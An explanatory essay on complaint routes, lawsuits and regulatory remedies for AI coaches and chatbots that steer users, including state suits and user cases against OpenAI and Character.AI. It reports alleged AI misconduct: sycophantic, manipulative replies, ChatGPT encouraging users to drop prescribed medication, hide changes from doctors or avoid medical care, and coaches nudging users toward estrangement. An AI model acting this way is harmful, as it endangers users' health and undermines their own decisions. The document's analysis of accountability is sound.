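Relatives are sometimes the first to notice a problem. Suppose a woman seeing a psychologist has stopped calling her brother. The HCPC accepts complaints from anyone, so he could complain, but he wouldn't know what she and the psychologist had said to each other, and the psychologist would have a duty of confidentiality to her. If she told the investigators that she was happy with her treatment, the case would probably end there.

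### Where users of an AI coach can complain

A complaint about an AI coach would naturally start with the company, which can correct the coach for every user at once. But the company would be investigating its own product, and it usually has no duty to explain or publish the result. Researchers at Binghamton University observe in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) that when a chatbot's health advice causes harm, "no record exists outside the platform" and users have no channel for reporting it.

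Users can complain to public agencies, though none does quite what a licensing board does. Illinois's licensing department can fine a company for offering therapy without a licensed professional, but the law may not cover a product sold as a walking coach. The Federal Trade Commission takes reports from anyone about deceptive or unfair business practices. It uses them to look for patterns and bring cases, but doesn't resolve individual disputes.

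State consumer-protection offices are probably the most useful of these agencies. Under Utah's general law on AI, the state can impose a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, according to National Law Review. The total would depend on how a court counted violations. If an AI coach misled people in 10,000 conversations and the court counted each one as a violation, the company could owe $25 million, but if the court counted the faulty instruction behind them as a single violation, the company would owe at most $2,500.

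State attorneys general have shown interest in how chatbots influence users, as well as in physical danger. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" replies that flatter users, distort reality or encourage emotional dependence, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The letter wasn't binding, but several states have since gone to court.

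Kentucky sued Character Technologies on January 8, 2026, accusing it of encouraging children's isolation and "psychological manipulation," among other harms. The suit relies on the state's consumer-protection, data-protection and privacy laws and on unjust enrichment, a claim to recover money that a company shouldn't have gained. Unlike Pennsylvania's suit against the same company, Kentucky's consumer-protection claims don't depend on a character claiming to be a doctor, so they could apply to a friendly character that never mentions a profession.

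On October 14, eight states separately sued OpenAI. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users trust it, which they say can reinforce dangerous beliefs. Their main legal claim is that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety. In Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson points to protections for younger users, such as parental controls and break reminders, and says that no system is perfect. No court has ruled on the allegations.

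A deception claim might succeed against a company whose AI coach steers users without telling them. If the company advertised that the coach helps users reach their own goals, but chose between versions of it by how many subscriptions each sold, a state could argue that the advertisement was false. The state wouldn't have to show that any particular user made a bad decision. The company could reduce this risk by promising less in its advertising.

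### Lawsuits by users and families

In January 2026, Character.AI settled several lawsuits (PhillyVoice, 2026), including one brought by the mother of a Florida teenager who had died by suicide after a long emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot. A settlement can spare a grieving family years of litigation, but no court then decides whether the company was responsible, and other companies don't learn what the law requires of them.

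Several suits against OpenAI include detailed accounts of ChatGPT steering users. David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington State, began using ChatGPT in June 2025 to help him write poetry and soon relied on it for medical advice. According to his complaint, when he decided not to take a mood stabilizer his doctor had prescribed, ChatGPT replied that he had "every right" to stop and offered to help him come off it. He later spent several weeks in psychiatric care, first voluntarily and then involuntarily.

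Rosenthal's lawyers argue that OpenAI broke California's law against practicing medicine without a license and sold a defective product without adequate warnings. They blame ChatGPT's "repeated encouragement and constant praise," which they say overrode his reluctance. OpenAI didn't respond to CBS News' request for comment. The company could point out that Rosenthal had a history of depression and bipolar symptoms, and that by his own account ChatGPT sometimes urged him to follow his doctor's orders.

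Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued in July 2026 after surviving blood clots in his lungs. He alleges that ChatGPT reassured him about his symptoms for weeks and recommended rest at home. Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him* describes his claim that the software stored details of his faith and used them in its health advice. ARY News' *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026) quotes a message telling him that "even this is under God's watch." A counselor might also use a client's religion to comfort him, but if the allegation is true, the comfort in this case helped keep him away from a doctor.

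OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that treating chatbots as the only factor oversimplifies how people make medical decisions. The second point is fair about causation, since Winters also chose not to see a doctor, but it is less persuasive if the chatbot influenced that choice.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI on October 27. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports their claim that ChatGPT was effectively practicing medicine without a license when it drew up a schedule for reducing her seizure medication. They also allege that it encouraged her to hide the change from her doctors (Black Enterprise, *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication*, 2026). If so, it discouraged her from talking to the people most likely to correct its advice. OpenAI called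 the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that it involved an older version of ChatGPT.

Unlike most counseling clients, these plaintiffs have a record of the helper's exact words. A court can read the whole exchange, including the messages that recommended a doctor, but it can't tell from the transcript why the model replied as it did. To find out whether OpenAI had favored replies that kept people talking, the plaintiffs would need the company's internal records, which a court can order it to produce.

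All three cases also involve a medical emergency or a death, which gave the user or the family a reason to review the conversations. A man whose coach talked him out of a career would have no such event to alert him, and a lawyer would have trouble estimating his damages. The suits could lead companies to make their products more cautious about medication while leaving their influence on ordinary decisions unchanged.

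### Taking away a license and changing software

When a board revokes a counselor's license, she has to stop practicing as a counselor, and the board doesn't have to specify how she should have behaved. A court that acts against an AI system has more choices, but it has to say more precisely what must change.

| Remedy | What it could do about steering | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | Make harmful advice expensive | The user has to prove an injury |
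| Recovery of profits | Remove the gain from keeping people talking | A court has to estimate the gain |
| Injunction | Forbid a particular kind of reply | A vague order is hard to enforce |
| Retraining | Change how the model replies to everyone | Someone has to test whether it worked |
| Withdrawal | End the influence of one model or product | The company may release a similar one |

The most specific orders are the easiest to enforce. Michael Lines, a California man with bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions. He wants a court to make OpenAI end conversations about self-harm automatically, according to The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions, led to self-harm* (2026). An inspector could test in an afternoon whether the company had complied. But the order might also do harm, because it could cut off a user in crisis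 who was talking to no one else.

An order to make a model less agreeable would cover more steering, but a court would have to define "less agreeable." The court could require the company to run the same set of conversations before and after retraining and have an outside expert count how often the model endorsed one-sided accounts. The expert would also need to check whether retraining had side effects, such as replacing agreement with lectures.

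Withdrawing a model seems to be the closest equivalent to revoking a license, but its effect is limited because models don't stay in use for long. Winters asks for the withdrawal of GPT-4o, the model he used, but OpenAI retired it in February 2026, five months before he sued. The suits by Lines and Wan's parents concern the same model. An order that named only GPT-4o would now change very little, so a useful order would have to cover later models that fail the same test.

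A company can withdraw an AI model update quickly when it wants to. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering, then rolled the update back. No licensing board could change the behavior of a whole profession that way. But OpenAI acted on its own judgment, and a regulator would need the power to order a rollback when the company disagreed.

### Australia's code for unregistered practitioners

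Several Australian states can discipline counselors without licensing them. Psychologists in Australia have to register, but counselors don't have to register or pass an exam before starting work. These states, beginning with New South Wales, apply a code of conduct to unregistered health service providers. If a provider breaks the code and endangers the public, the state's health complaints body can ban them from providing health services, either temporarily during an investigation or permanently. It publishes the ban, and violating it is an offense.

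An Australian order can still apply when the person takes a new job under a different title. This closes a gap that remains in Utah, where a therapist who loses her license can keep working as a life coach.

Two of the code's rules directly concern steering. Practitioners must not try to dissuade clients from seeking or continuing medical treatment, and they must accept clients' right to make informed choices about their care. The first rule would cover much of what Winters and Wan's parents allege if it applied to software, and it is specific enough for an investigator to check a transcript for violations. The second is closer to the general problem of steering, but a practitioner who has steered a client can always say that the client made the choice.

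The code shares the usual weakness of complaint systems, which is that somebody normally has to be hurt, realize it and report it before anyone acts. Without an entry requirement, a dangerous practitioner's first clients have no protection, and an AI coach could have thousands of clients within a week.

A version for AI coaches would work only if the state could find the operator. Users may know only the name of an app, and the company behind it may be in another country. A state could require every operator to give its legal name, an address for legal papers and the name of a responsible manager. Orders should also bind the operator's successors, or the same people could put the same instructions into a new app. If an operator abroad ignored an order, the state would have to ask app stores and payment companies to stop serving it, which would work less well for a coach that people reach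 through a website.

The operator would also have to keep transcripts and a record of which model and instructions produced each reply. Storing intimate conversations for years is risky, since thieves could steal them and the operator might be tempted to study them for marketing. The law could reduce these risks by giving each user a copy and allowing the operator to open its own copy only for complaints and authorized audits. The operator should also preserve retired models. If the woman had talked to an AI coach about her brother, an investigator could then run the paired-client test on her own conversations.

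The complaints body would need the power to order an AI coach's withdrawal within days and to impose lesser penalties, such as an order to avoid a subject. In the United States, it would have to word these orders carefully after *Chiles v. Salazar*. An order not to press users toward any decision about their families would be easier to defend than an order not to encourage estrangement.

The body should also be able to start an investigation without a complaint, because the users a coach has persuaded most thoroughly are the least likely to complain. If it found a bias, it could require the operator to notify everyone who had discussed the same subject with the faulty version. Boards can rarely do this for a counselor's former clients. For example, the operator might tell a user who had cut off her brother that the coach had tended to favor cutting off relatives, and offer her the transcript.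 She might still decide that she was right, but she could reconsider knowing that the coach had been biased.
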